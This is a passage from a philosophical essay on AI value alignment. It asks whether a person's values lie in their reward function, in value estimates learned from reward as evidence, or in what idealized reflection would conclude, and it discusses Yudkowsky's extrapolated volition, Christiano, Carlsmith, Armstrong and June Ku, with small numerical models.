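Butlin's remaining reason for pessimism is that people may not have a reward function in the required sense. Psychologists and neuroscientists widely accept that human brains use more than one system to learn values. If these systems use different reward functions, no single function can be the target.

A single function can combine many drives, for example by adding the logarithm of how much someone eats to the logarithm of their social status. Each extra meal then adds less than the one before, so the agent will divide its efforts between food and status. Difficulty would arise if two learning systems scored the same evening differently, one favouring a party and the other a quiet night at home. An AI would need a rule for weighing the two systems, and neither system's reward function would contain that rule.

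Reinforcement learning might also be the wrong model of how people learn values and make choices. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, whom Butlin cites for this doubt, defend an alternative in which reward consists in reaching goals people have acquired. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question the broader assumption that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising a reward signal, and call it one of three dogmas of their field. None of this shows that people lack reward functions, and the behaviour of dopamine neurons gives some reason to think part of the brain works roughly as the theory requires. But a rough resemblance is not enough to make the reward function a target for an AI, which would need information on what the function rewards and by how much.

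### Why not go back to evolution?

If a person's real values are those that gave rise to the others, it is unclear why the search should stop at the reward function, which has a source of its own. A reader raised a related point about *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a 2024 essay by the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell. Harry Potter exists because somebody wrote him, so the reader asked who wrote a person's experience of pleasure and pain. The nervous system produces that experience, but the genome largely determines the nervous system, and evolution largely shaped the genome. By that reasoning, an AI meant to serve a person's values should pursue whatever natural selection favoured, but few people would accept an AI that tried to maximise the number of their descendants.

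The natural defence is that the reward function still operates in the person's brain, while natural selection operates outside it. That difference is real, but learned values operate in the brain too. If being in the brain is what counts, the skater's love of skating qualifies just as much as the reward function that produced it, and there is no longer a reason to locate the skater's values in the reward function instead.

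Butlin's test gives a better reason to stop at the reward function instead of going back to natural selection. A man whose donations to a sperm bank have produced five hundred children has done very well by the standard of natural selection, but his life may still be miserable. A high-reward life has a better chance of being good. But this argument makes the reward function a target because it tracks what is good for people, not because of its place in the causal history. If some set of learned values passed the test more easily, the same argument would favour those values.

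### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx (2026) agrees with much of this criticism but still gives reward signals a central place. *Evidentialism about Reward*, his talk at UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, starts from what he calls the puzzle of reward. Whatever serves as reward in people should be simple enough for inborn signals to supply, since newborns have to learn from it. It should also be what people are trying to achieve.

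Signals triggered by food or injury are simple, but they make poor aims, as the electrode shows. Goals such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish are much better aims, and Juechems and Summerfield's alternative relies on goals like these. But people apparently acquire them by learning, and in this theory a learner needs an aim before it can learn anything, which these goals were supposed to provide.

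De Font-Reaulx's solution, which he calls evidentialism, is to give the two jobs to different things. Reward signals teach the brain, and the aim is *basic value*, a hidden quantity that the mind tries to estimate using reward signals as evidence. He compares this with seeing how far away a tree is. Light from the tree produces a signal in the retina, which the brain uses to estimate the distance. The estimate is about the tree, not the retina. In the same way, a meal sets off a reward signal, which the brain uses to update its estimate of the meal's basic value, but the estimate is not about the signal.

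On this view, wireheading resembles an optical illusion. Someone who knows that an electrode is producing the signal has no more reason to trust it than to believe that a stick bends in water. De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational AI agent built this way would not wirehead, because doing so would create misleading evidence about its own goal. This depends on the agent knowing where its signals come from.

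Reasoning can also change an estimate without any new reward. In one of his examples, a person wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less.

Love and science are no longer means to a signal either. De Font-Reaulx holds that every motivation aims to track expected basic value. Some people will find this almost as bad, since a father wants his daughter to be happy and has probably never thought about basic value. The comparison with perception helps a little. A driver who brakes for a tree isn't thinking about distance estimates, but the tree's nearness affects what the driver does through such an estimate.

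### A sweet food that is not very good

The model behind evidentialism adds a hidden parameter to ordinary reinforcement learning. Call it φ. It fixes the basic value u_φ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. The agent never observes φ. It receives a signal o, whose probability depends on what happened and on φ:

P(o | s, a, s′, φ)

An ideal agent would start with probabilities for the possible values of φ, revise them by Bayes' rule after each signal, and value each action by averaging over the values that remain plausible. Its estimates approach the truth if its model of the signals is right and the signals are not systematically misleading.

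Simpler learners can get there too. A learner can put the signal o where the reward would go in the usual update rule, and if it keeps a separate estimate for each situation, its estimates will approach the correct ones provided that the signal is right on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_φ(s, a, s′)

If a food with basic value 0.2 gave a signal of 0 half the time and 0.4 the other half, the errors would cancel out, but errors that are always in the same direction don't. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a person whose hidden target is healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar.

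Suppose a sweet food has a basic value of 0.2 and always gives a signal of 1.0. Two people who have never tried it both start with an estimate of 0 and learn at a rate of 0.5. One learns from the full signal. The other knows that sweetness inflates the signal by 0.8 and subtracts that amount before learning.

| Helpings | Estimate at face value | Estimate after subtracting 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
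| 2 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.1875 |
| Limit | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If there is also a soup with a basic value of 0.5 and an accurate signal, then once both people have learned about both foods, the trusting one prefers the sweet food and the other prefers the soup. An AI that took the innate reward function as its target would serve the sweet food, as the trusting person prefers, because it gives twice the signal that the soup does.

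The diner was mistaken because they had too few plates of B, and more would have helped. But here, each extra helping takes the trusting person further from 0.2. If evidentialism is right, an AI can't find out what people value just by letting them try everything.

### Learning about one's own values

Wentworth and Lorell reached a similar view in 2024 by noticing how people talk. Someone may say that they thought they wanted a thing but were disappointed when they got it. This sounds like correcting a belief about one's own values, and Wentworth and Lorell think it often is. They distinguish *learning about* something, which requires a representation of it, from merely adapting to it. In their view, people learn about their values, using reward signals as evidence.

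In their example, a man tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys it and concludes that it is good. Then he learns that he is eating ant larvae. He feels disgusted, and his opinion of the dish falls. Next he hears that escamoles are very healthy. He already values health, so his opinion rises again, though he has felt no new reward. Finally, he reflects that he would feel disgusted by any insect in his mouth. His disgust is therefore weak evidence about whether he values this dish, and he partly discounts it.

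Statisticians call the last step "explaining away". If the pavement is wet, it may have rained. If you then learn that the sprinklers were on overnight, rain becomes less likely because the sprinklers account for the water.

Wentworth and Lorell explain what these beliefs are about by comparing values to Harry Potter. He doesn't exist, but readers can be right or wrong about him, and they can predict the next chapter much better if they think of him as a single boy. Likewise, Wentworth and Lorell say, a person has real values to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly describes their reward signals. They accept that the signals might not fit any compact description, in which case the person would have no real values to learn about.

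The proposal also gives a rule for distinguishing a change in values from a change in beliefs. If pregnancy changes a woman's reward signals for a long time, two valuations may describe her life better than one, in which case her values have changed. If a man discovers that he is too squeamish to gain power by crushing people, and would have been just as squeamish years ago, one valuation fits his whole life and he was wrong about himself.

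A reader tested the rule on rats that dislike very salty water until their bodies run short of salt, and then seek it out. The reader thought these rats had always valued keeping their bodies in balance. The reply was that this is correct if it describes the signals more compactly. The rule works well for the rats because the reward function already accounts for the state of the body.

### The reluctant sadist

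Another reader asked about a man who feels pleasure whenever he hurts someone, wishes he didn't, and never acts on it. If human values lie in the innate reward function and his pleasure is inborn, cruelty is one of his fundamental values. An AI that served those values would look for people, or at least simulated people, for him to hurt.

Wentworth and Lorell's approach allows a more sensible answer. The man can consider two possible causes of his pleasure, an inborn quirk or a real value that he places on other people's pain. Suppose he starts by giving the value a 20 per cent chance and the quirk an independent 10 per cent chance. Suppose also that either would certainly produce the pleasure and that nothing else would. The chance that he feels it is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Once he feels it, the chance that he really values cruelty rises to 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71 per cent. If he then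 becomes certain that he has the quirk, that chance falls back to 20 per cent.

So explaining away cancels the evidence from his pleasure and leaves him with the probability he started from. Someone who started at 90 per cent would end at 90 per cent. The method does not show that he rejects cruelty, because the conclusion depends on what he believed about himself beforehand.

This view also requires distinguishing quirks from values, which is hard. The pleasure of eating when hungry also comes from an inborn response, yet nobody dismisses it as a quirk. One reader asked how to know that such built-in reactions aren't values. That led to the question of what "real values" are, which the Harry Potter essay later addressed.

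Byrnes suggests a less flattering account, in which people disown an urge when the thought of themselves pursuing it feels bad, often for social reasons. He thinks this is why some people say that a drug has hacked their reward system, while others, who like the thought of themselves pursuing it, say that they love it. In the same way, the sadist would disown his pleasure because he hates the idea of being cruel, and that hatred would have grown out of other innate drives, such as compassion or a wish for approval. An AI should leave his cruelty alone on either account, but on Byrnes's the reason is that two of the man's motives conflict, and neither is simply an error.

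Evidentialism has less evidence to draw on when a sadist enjoys his cruelty and is happy to be cruel, because nothing in his mind indicates that the pleasure is misleading. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, mention sadists and sociopaths when they doubt that AI should follow human preferences at all. Evidentialism helps only with identifying the sadist's values accurately, which is a separate task from deciding whether to serve them.

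### Choosing one's own reward signals

Suppose a woman wakes up without any reward signals, so nothing delights or disgusts her, but she has a device that can program her responses however she likes. The reader who proposed this case asked how her signals could be evidence of anything once she had programmed them herself. It seems more natural to say that she would use her values to choose the signals.

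The defence was that a brain normally stores copies of what it has learned. An engineer whose message database fails can rebuild it from a temporary copy, but the database is still the authoritative record the rest of the time. The woman could likewise use her remembered estimates to restore something like her old rewards. A mind that had never had rewards or values would have no reason to prefer one setting to another.

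The comparison is good, but it partly supports the view that values are what guides choice now. During the failure, the woman's values are recorded only in her current estimates. If she used the device to start enjoying vegetables, as people already try to do by less direct means, those estimates would control the signals that are supposed to correct them.

De Font-Reaulx's version handles this case better, because basic value does not change when the signals do. Rewards that she had programmed herself would be no evidence about it, just as a photograph she had faked would be no evidence about the view from her window. But once the original signals stopped, she would get no new evidence about her values and could correct any remaining mistakes about them only by thinking.

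### Whether there is anything definite to extract

The person who subtracted 0.8 from the sweet food's signal knew the size of the error, but the example left out how they knew it. The signal is basic value plus distortion, so a signal of 1.0 could be 0.2 plus 0.8, 0.7 plus 0.3, or 1.0 with no distortion. Eating more of the food can't show which is right, because the signal is 1.0 in every case. *Reinforcement Learning with Imperceptible Rewards* describes a more general problem of this kind, in which reward depends on a state of the world that the learner can't perceive. The learner then can't, in general, learn to do well, even assuming that no mistake is irreversible. Evidentialism avoids this problem only by assuming a known connection between signals and basic value.

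A brain scan might show that the same circuit responds to sugar and to a calorie-free sweetener. The response to the sweetener looks like an error if the circuit's purpose is to detect calories. But that purpose has to come from the circuit's evolutionary function, and someone who has rejected evolution as the source of people's values can't easily use it to decide which pleasures are mistaken.

Wentworth and Lorell could say that the sweet food's value is whatever the shortest description of the signals assigns to it. If the signal has been 1.0 all the person's life, the shortest description is that they value the food at 1.0. Splitting the signal into a value of 0.2 and a constant distortion of 0.8 makes the description longer and predicts nothing new. So looking for the shortest description explains why a single drug rush looks like a fault, but gives no obvious reason to discount a lifelong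 taste for sugar. By the same test, a lifelong disgust at insects should also count as a value, although the man in their example discounts it.

Byrnes raises a more basic doubt. Saying that people learn about their values implies that there is a fact for their desires to converge on, and he doesn't believe there is one. The authors' position allows a partial answer, since some of a person's value estimates might correspond to something definite and others might not. A parent's love for their child might correspond to something definite, while their feelings about modern architecture might depend entirely on whom they met at university.

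De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by what it does in the mind, as the quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. This definition does not require anything in the world to match it. He imagines Kurt, who spends his life pursuing holiness. Psychologists could fully explain Kurt's behaviour by saying that he is trying to become holy, even if holiness doesn't exist.

That is enough for a theory of motivation, but an AI trying to help Kurt would need more. It could learn from his brain that he sought holiness and how holy he thought each way of life was. It could also correct some of his beliefs, such as whether the monks at a particular monastery keep their vows. If there is no further fact about how holy each way of life is, the AI has no hidden quantity to maximise for him, and it must rely on what Kurt thinks now or what he would think after more reflection.

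## The view that values are what reflection would arrive at

A third group of writers identifies Kurt's values with what he would conclude about a monastery's holiness if he visited it, read more theology and thought for another twenty years. There may be a fact about what he would conclude even if there is no hidden fact about how holy the monastery is. On this view, the diner's low opinion of dish B is only a starting point, and the diner's values are the conclusions he would reach from there by thinking well.

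The best-known version of this view is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes a first goal for an extremely powerful AI. He was open about how unfinished it was, and noted in the paper that parts had gone out of date within two days.

### Fred and the diamond

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of A Fred's *decision*, but says that his *volition* is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Giving Fred box A would do what he asked but would not help him.

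Yudkowsky describes the problem in several ways. Fred will be disappointed by box A and will later wish he had chosen B. He also wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along and named A only because he guessed wrong. These descriptions agree in Fred's case, but they can conflict in others. If box A contained a drug that made people glad of whatever they had chosen, Fred would look back on A with satisfaction, although he had wanted a diamond.

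The present-policy view can handle the boxes, since Fred already wants the diamond. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want the code of a safe AI to be. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions he can't yet ask. His possible future selves would write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in any of those selves. Yet he already has some relevant wishes. He has never seen a paperclip, but he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

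To work out Fred's volition, an AI would take a detailed model of his present mind, add its own knowledge, and run some procedure on the two. A procedure isn't extrapolation just because someone calls it that. Yudkowsky jokes that someone could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant and interpret the waving of its leaves. The substance of his proposal is the conditions he puts on the procedure.

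### The conditions

Yudkowsky asks what people would wish if they "knew more" and "thought faster". If Fred knew more, he would choose the right box. Thinking faster would help a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, because after another week of thought he would see and prefer a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

The people reflecting should also be "more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and someone must stop him. An AI that can examine Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve and has made up the rest. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. It predicts that this hope will deepen over the years, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition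 does not include killing Steve.

That verdict draws on Fred's present state (his hope and his belief about hatred), his history (the discovery that hatred produced the plan) and a prediction that his hope will deepen. If he had instead wished to become more ruthless, the same condition would have counted in favour of the killing.

Yudkowsky's extrapolation also supposes that people had "grown up farther together". People change one another, so he does not want the AI to predict who each person would become alone in a padded cell. The AI should include the social influences that make people kinder, although people may judge some other influences not worth including.

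The remaining conditions concern how to combine and control the results. The AI should act where extrapolation converges and leave options open where it doesn't. It should also act where different people's wishes support one another. This differs from taking a vote, because a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. The AI also leaves out any desire that Fred would not want to count, and it adopts a different procedure altogether if people would want that.

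| Condition | What the present person supplies | What the AI must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Aims | How true beliefs would alter choices |
| Thought faster | Ways of reasoning | Where longer thought would lead |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Wishes about their own character | How they would change if those wishes came true |
| Had grown up farther together | Ways of responding to others | The effects of years of mutual influence |
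| Extrapolated as we wish | Standards for which desires should count | What those standards would exclude |

The proposal therefore starts from the present person and takes some of its rules from them, but it gets its answer from predicted changes. According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, the starting point matters because what is right for a person depends on extrapolating the mind they have at one particular moment. If a pill would make someone want to murder children, taking it would not make murder right. The person would then want something other than what is right. Extrapolated volition therefore differs from a forecast of what someone will actually come to want.

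Infants are a hard case for any procedure that relies on the present person. Yudkowsky observes that a baby's genes and parents guide it toward adulthood, but nothing in its mind at six months does. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might therefore produce an immensely capable baby. To get an ordinary adult, the AI has to include ordinary development in the extrapolation, even though the baby can't ask for it.

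### Vetoes from distant selves

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is uncertainty in the result, such as a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want a banana once he had one but would complain if nobody gave him one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short. At medium distance he would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

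All three should make the AI less willing to act, but this should apply more to bringing things about than to preventing them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons that nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should consult its programmers or shut down safely instead of guessing.

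The rule makes sense where a wrong action is harder to undo than a wrong delay. But blocking an action can also do irreversible harm. If distant selves vetoed a vaccine for incomprehensible reasons, people would die while everyone waited for an explanation. Later in the paper, Yudkowsky worries that including the rule in the AI's starting procedure would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to improve, and he moves it to a list of features that people might choose for themselves afterwards.

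Yudkowsky wants improvement to be easy because he expects moral opinion to keep changing. Slavery once seemed normal, and racial segregation on American buses is within living memory. Some practice common today might look just as bad to our descendants, and an AI that preserved our present values would preserve that practice. He therefore treats his proposal as a first step. Its main task is to work out what procedure people would want instead, which could be a constitution, another kind of AI, or no AI.

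This looks circular, because it seems to ask what people would count as wisdom if they were wiser. Yudkowsky answers this by starting with improvements that don't presuppose a definition of wisdom, such as knowing more and thinking faster. One can ask what Fred would mean by "wise" if he had those improvements, and then what a Fred who was wiser in that sense would mean by it. Each repetition moves further from the actual Fred, but the process always starts with him.

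Yudkowsky also considers appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could only accept or reject it. But even a good outcome might appal the judge. He suggests that if Americans of 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. A judge should feel disgust if the extrapolation has gone wrong, but that disgust would not prove that it had.

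### One person with time to think

Yudkowsky's paper describes what the procedure should do but not how to build it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) gave a more exact version of such a goal in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Indirect normativity, Nick Bostrom's term, means specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*).

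*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* divides the construction into two steps, modeling a single human brain mathematically and specifying a hypothetical environment for it. The environment gives the simulated person vast resources and as much time as they need to deliberate, and whatever they finally decide defines the AI's goal. The AI could reason about the result without running the whole simulation, much as a mathematician can prove things about a number too large to write down.

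In the earlier notation, Christiano's proposal runs the settings θₜ, the learning rule L and the reward function R forward together, so nobody has to separate them or decide which contains the person's values. But somebody still has to choose E, the course of experience and thought. The simulated diner, for example, may never learn that dish B is good unless they think to simulate eating it a few more times. A person who spends thousands of years alone with a computer might also become very odd. Yudkowsky's condition about growing up together partly protects against this.

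Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, the proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI. He has since pointed out that an AI might be able to gain power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. He also worries that hypothetical people very unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions. His later version relies on people who live in the real world under an AI's protection and can pass decisions on to later, better-informed people.

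If a person's values are defined as whatever the simulation outputs, that output cannot be mistaken. Anyone who worries that isolation would warp the simulated person and lead to bad conclusions must be judging the output by some other standard. Christiano's construction therefore works better as a way to find out what someone values than as an account of what their values are.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that indirect approaches only postpone the problem. They do, but it can be sensible to leave a hard decision to someone with more time, if that person still decides on our behalf.

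### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers developed similar theories well before Yudkowsky. Arbital names Peter Railton and John Harsanyi as two of his closest predecessors. In 1986, Railton held that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want the actual person to want. He gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so a better-informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids.

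In Railton's theory, the improved Lonnie is an adviser. He is not thirsty himself, and what matters is what he wants for the thirsty Lonnie. This distinction answers one argument in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which is that if our improved selves knew everything, they might lack most of our desires, just as people who already know a film don't want to watch it. A reader replied that he could recommend a film he had enjoyed without wanting to see it again.

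The essay's other example is harder to answer. A hunter-gatherer wants to kill many animals and become chief. With a different upbringing, the same man might have been a vegetarian mathematician. If learning turns him into that mathematician before he advises the hunter, he may no longer see what was good about being chief, and his advice may reflect only his new tastes.

In the 1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati turned doubts of this kind into general objections to ideal advisers. To compare all the lives open to someone, an adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel argued that nobody can know them all this way. For instance, part of the experience of a sheltered religious life may be never having known any other, so an adviser who has already lived as a rock musician can't experience it properly. The adviser could forget each life before starting the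 next and recover the memories at the end, but would still have to judge them from some particular point of view, and the musician and the believer would judge them differently.

Rosati objects that what people can appreciate depends on their personality. The traits that let someone enjoy solitude may prevent them from feeling what a sociable person gets from a crowded party. An adviser changed enough to appreciate everything might be so unlike the original person that they would have no special reason to follow the advice.

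These objections do not affect the case of Lonnie and the milk, because his informed self differs from him by only one medical fact. They matter more for choices about what kind of life to lead. An AI trying to determine whether a woman should enter a convent could not simply rely on what a fully informed version of her would advise, since there may be several such versions who would give different advice.

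In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) takes full information to its extreme by imagining "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that bounce between tiny machines. He can't explain why, except by comparing the patterns to happiness and abstract jazz, and he insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake. Carlsmith knows that he would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but he can't tell from this whether the change would reveal his values or replace them.

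### When reflection settles, and where

"Reflection converges" can mean that each person's views eventually stop changing, or that everyone's views end up in the same place. The first can happen without the second, as a small model shows.

Two brothers are each torn between loyalty to their family and equal concern for everyone. Let w be the weight that a brother gives to loyalty, between 0 and 1, so that 1 − w is the weight he gives to equal concern. Each round of reflection changes w as follows:

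w_new = w + w(1 − w)(2w − 1)

The factor 2w − 1 is positive when w is above one half and negative when it is below, so each round strengthens whichever ideal is already stronger. The factors w and 1 − w make the change zero when a person is fully committed to one ideal.

The rule expands to w_new = 3w² − 2w³, which is also the probability that at least two of three arguments support loyalty if each does so independently with probability w. One can therefore picture a round of reflection as thinking of three arguments, each more likely to support the side one already prefers, and leaning towards the side most of them support.

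One brother starts at 0.49 and the other at 0.51.

| Rounds of reflection | First brother | Second brother |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.510 |
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.515 |
| 5 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| 12 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |

Both brothers' views settle, but on opposite ideals. Near 0.5, each round increases a weight's distance from 0.5 by about 50 per cent, so a tiny difference soon becomes a large one. A brother at exactly 0.5 would stay there, but the slightest push would send him to one of the ends. An AI that misread the first brother's starting weight by 0.02 could attribute the wrong ideal to him with complete confidence.

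Under other rules, people converge. If each round takes a person halfway to 0.7, so that w_new = w + ½(0.7 − w), both brothers approach 0.7 and any error in reading their starting weights shrinks towards zero. Reflection that corrects factual mistakes may work like this, because the evidence leads everyone towards the same answer. There is less reason to expect convergence when people choose between ideals, and nobody has measured which rule better describes human reflection over long periods.

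The order in which people hear arguments can also decide the outcome. Suppose the brothers have a sister whose w starts at 0.5. She hears an argument for loyalty that raises w by 0.1 and an opposing argument that lowers it by 0.1, and after each she reflects for one round under the first rule. If she hears the argument for loyalty first, w rises to 0.6 and reflection takes it to 0.648. The opposing argument lowers it to 0.548, which is still above one half, so further reflection takes it to 1. In the opposite order, w goes to 0.4, then 0.352, then 0.452, and further reflection takes it to 0. If she hears both arguments before she reflects, w returns to 0.5 and stays there.

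She has heard the same two arguments in every case, so an instruction to extrapolate what she would think "after hearing all the arguments" would not determine an answer.

The numbers are invented, but real lives often seem to work this way. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man meets Suzy, a medical student who loves the Stoics and is interested in cryptocurrency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending his time with libertarians. In another, an altruist learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. He now thinks the novel would brainwash him, but after reading it he would think it had opened his eyes. Anyone extrapolating his values has to decide first whether he reads it.

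Yudkowsky accepted that his procedure might have several stable endpoints, each best by its own standard. He did not mind which one humanity reached, as long as it was a good place to live. That seems reasonable if the endpoints differ about as much as Denmark and New Zealand do, but less comforting if they differ as much as the two brothers do. June Ku's proposal instead gives weight to many possible continuations of a person's thinking.

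### Who chooses the procedure

If different procedures lead to different values, someone has to choose among the procedures. Carlsmith considers whether facts alone could settle the choice, without reference to anyone's attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate, because a person who has it has no facts left to learn. But it doesn't resolve a person's inner conflicts. Facts about the world don't determine how much a moral theory's simplicity should count against an intuition, or whether decisions made calmly should overrule those made in the heat of the moment.

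Another option is to use the procedure that the person actually prefers, as Yudkowsky does when he appeals to the people we wish we were. Carlsmith objects that people can be as undecided about how to reflect as they are about anything else. He also finds it unclear why a desire about one's desires, such as the reluctant sadist's wish not to enjoy cruelty, should prevail over an ordinary desire. Finally, he argues that a person's preferred procedure might itself be a mistake. Someone who discovers that their method of reflection would make them abandon something they cherish may reasonably give up the method instead.

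That suggests using the procedure that people *would* prefer after reflecting properly, but this is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. It isn't enough that people would approve of a procedure after going through it, because almost any procedure could pass that test. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing because it led to more paperclips.

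Christiano, in reply to Carlsmith, agreed that idealisation does not work as a definition of what is good, but still thought it a useful guide. People could improve their situation in small steps, each approved by the person taking it. They would start with obvious improvements, such as removing the danger of extinction, and then be better placed to choose the next step.

This is good advice for the early steps, and following it doesn't require trusting galaxy Joe right away. But small steps can add up to a change the person would have rejected at the start. The second brother's first round of reflection moves him only from 0.51 to 0.515, and he would probably accept such a small change. After twelve more rounds, he cares about nothing but his family, which he might have found appalling when he began.

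Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self already has the answer to what a person should value. People can treat the views of their possible selves as advice, and give some more authority than others, but they still have to decide what to value. If he is right, an AI can't identify all of a person's values, however good its predictions are, because some of those values won't exist until the person makes a choice.

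### Agreement among people

An AI that serves everyone must also combine their extrapolated values, and the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks that extrapolation makes this harder. In a short post on the proposal, usually abbreviated CEV, he compares a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Knowing their ideologies would help little in predicting whether they are polite to their neighbours, more in predicting how they vote, and most in predicting what each would do with complete power over the universe. Each one's paradise would probably be hell for the others. Since extrapolation moves people away from everyday decisions and towards those ideals, Armstrong suggests combining humanity's present values first and then extrapolating the result.

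Even in the brothers' model, the order of combining and reflecting can reverse the outcome. Suppose three people start at 0.49, 0.49 and 0.55. If they combine their values first, the average is 0.51, and reflection leads to 1, which is complete loyalty to family. If each reflects alone first, two end at 0 and one at 1. Their average is then one third, and further reflection together leads to 0.

One reply to Armstrong, apparently from Yudkowsky, was that the AI would model how the Christian would decide if he expected the same consequences of each action as the AI does, rather than tell him that God does not exist and record his protests. The Christian would then be judging concrete situations that he might live in, so his abstract ideology would matter much less. When Armstrong asked whether this had always been the plan, the respondent said he hadn't formulated the issue explicitly at the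 time and was still unsure how to balance what people say against their urges.

The reply is convincing when people disagree because they expect different things to happen. A Marxist and a libertarian who both foresaw exactly how a factory would treat its workers might agree about a good deal, but they could still disagree about who should own it.

Another commenter expected people to reach agreement through compromise, as they increasingly have in the past. Yudkowsky's paper gives a further reason for hope, which is that hatreds have different targets and tend to cancel out, while people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, wish for compatible things. But he admits that agreement might not be benign. If 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might agree to exclude everyone else. He was unwilling to rig the procedure against this,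 because he thought that would amount to the programmers taking over the world, so their only option would be to refuse to run it.

Giving each community an AI that served its own extrapolated values would avoid the need for agreement. One of Armstrong's readers objected that this would make the division into communities permanent, even if people later learned something that made them regret it. Yudkowsky had given a similar reason for starting with humanity as a whole. He argued that a collective procedure could still let individuals go their own way, but once each individual had a separate procedure, none of them could change the rules that govern how they interact.

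### Acting on what the extrapolations share

The most practical response to this disagreement is to act only where the extrapolations agree and to keep options open elsewhere. Yudkowsky built this into his proposal, and Carlsmith finds some merit in it. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible selves would devote themselves to producing helium or eating bricks. They might all create a world that he would rightly prefer to the one he would create now, even if they disagreed about the details.

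In the brothers' case, an AI could help the family with food, health and safety, which both ideals recommend, and let the brothers decide about loyalty themselves. It would not need to know whether either of them started at 0.49 or 0.51.

How much this permits depends on which extrapolations the AI consults. If it includes every process that could change a mind, some version of Fred will want almost anything, and the versions will agree on nothing. If it includes only gentle and familiar kinds of reflection, they will agree on much more, but much of that agreement will come from the choice of procedures. One modest way to make that choice is to base it partly on the person's present values. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* recommends looking for an adequate way to resolve conflicts among a person's values instead of a perfect one. An adequate way must not lead to anything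 disastrous by the person's current values. A strong value must also strongly influence the result, unless the person's other values strongly oppose it.

This would rule out galaxy Joe's patterns of light if they included nothing Joe now cares about. It could also prevent the kind of moral growth Yudkowsky was concerned about, because a slaveholder might have judged abolition a disaster by the values he held at the time.

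Keeping options open is not always possible, either. A woman of forty may be unsure whether she wants a child, and her possible selves may be evenly split between those glad they had one and those glad they didn't. An AI can give her accurate information about her chances and help her freeze her eggs, but it can't give her the thousand years to think that Christiano's simulated person might have. If it waits for her extrapolated selves to agree, she will probably end up without a child.

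## June Ku's proposal to let a brain's own standards revise its values

Under June Ku's proposal, MetaEthical.AI, an AI could advise that woman even if her possible selves disagreed. It would weight each possible self, partly by how well that self had followed the woman's own standards for changing her mind, and then combine their preferences into one set of values. Ku, who came to the problem from academic philosophy and programming, released the proposal in 2019 as commented computer code and summarised it in English later that year in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*.

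Ku grants that an AI serving human values as they are today might be misaligned, and hopes for one that serves an idealised version of them. Yudkowsky named several of the idealising conditions himself, such as knowing more and thinking faster, while Ku looks for them in the person's brain.

### From a brain to a decision algorithm

*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. A causal model, in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, specifies how each variable depends on others, so anyone who has it can work out what would happen if something changed. Such a model of the woman's brain would predict its next physical state under any input, including inputs she will never receive. But it would describe only physical events, without labelling any of them as wanting a child.

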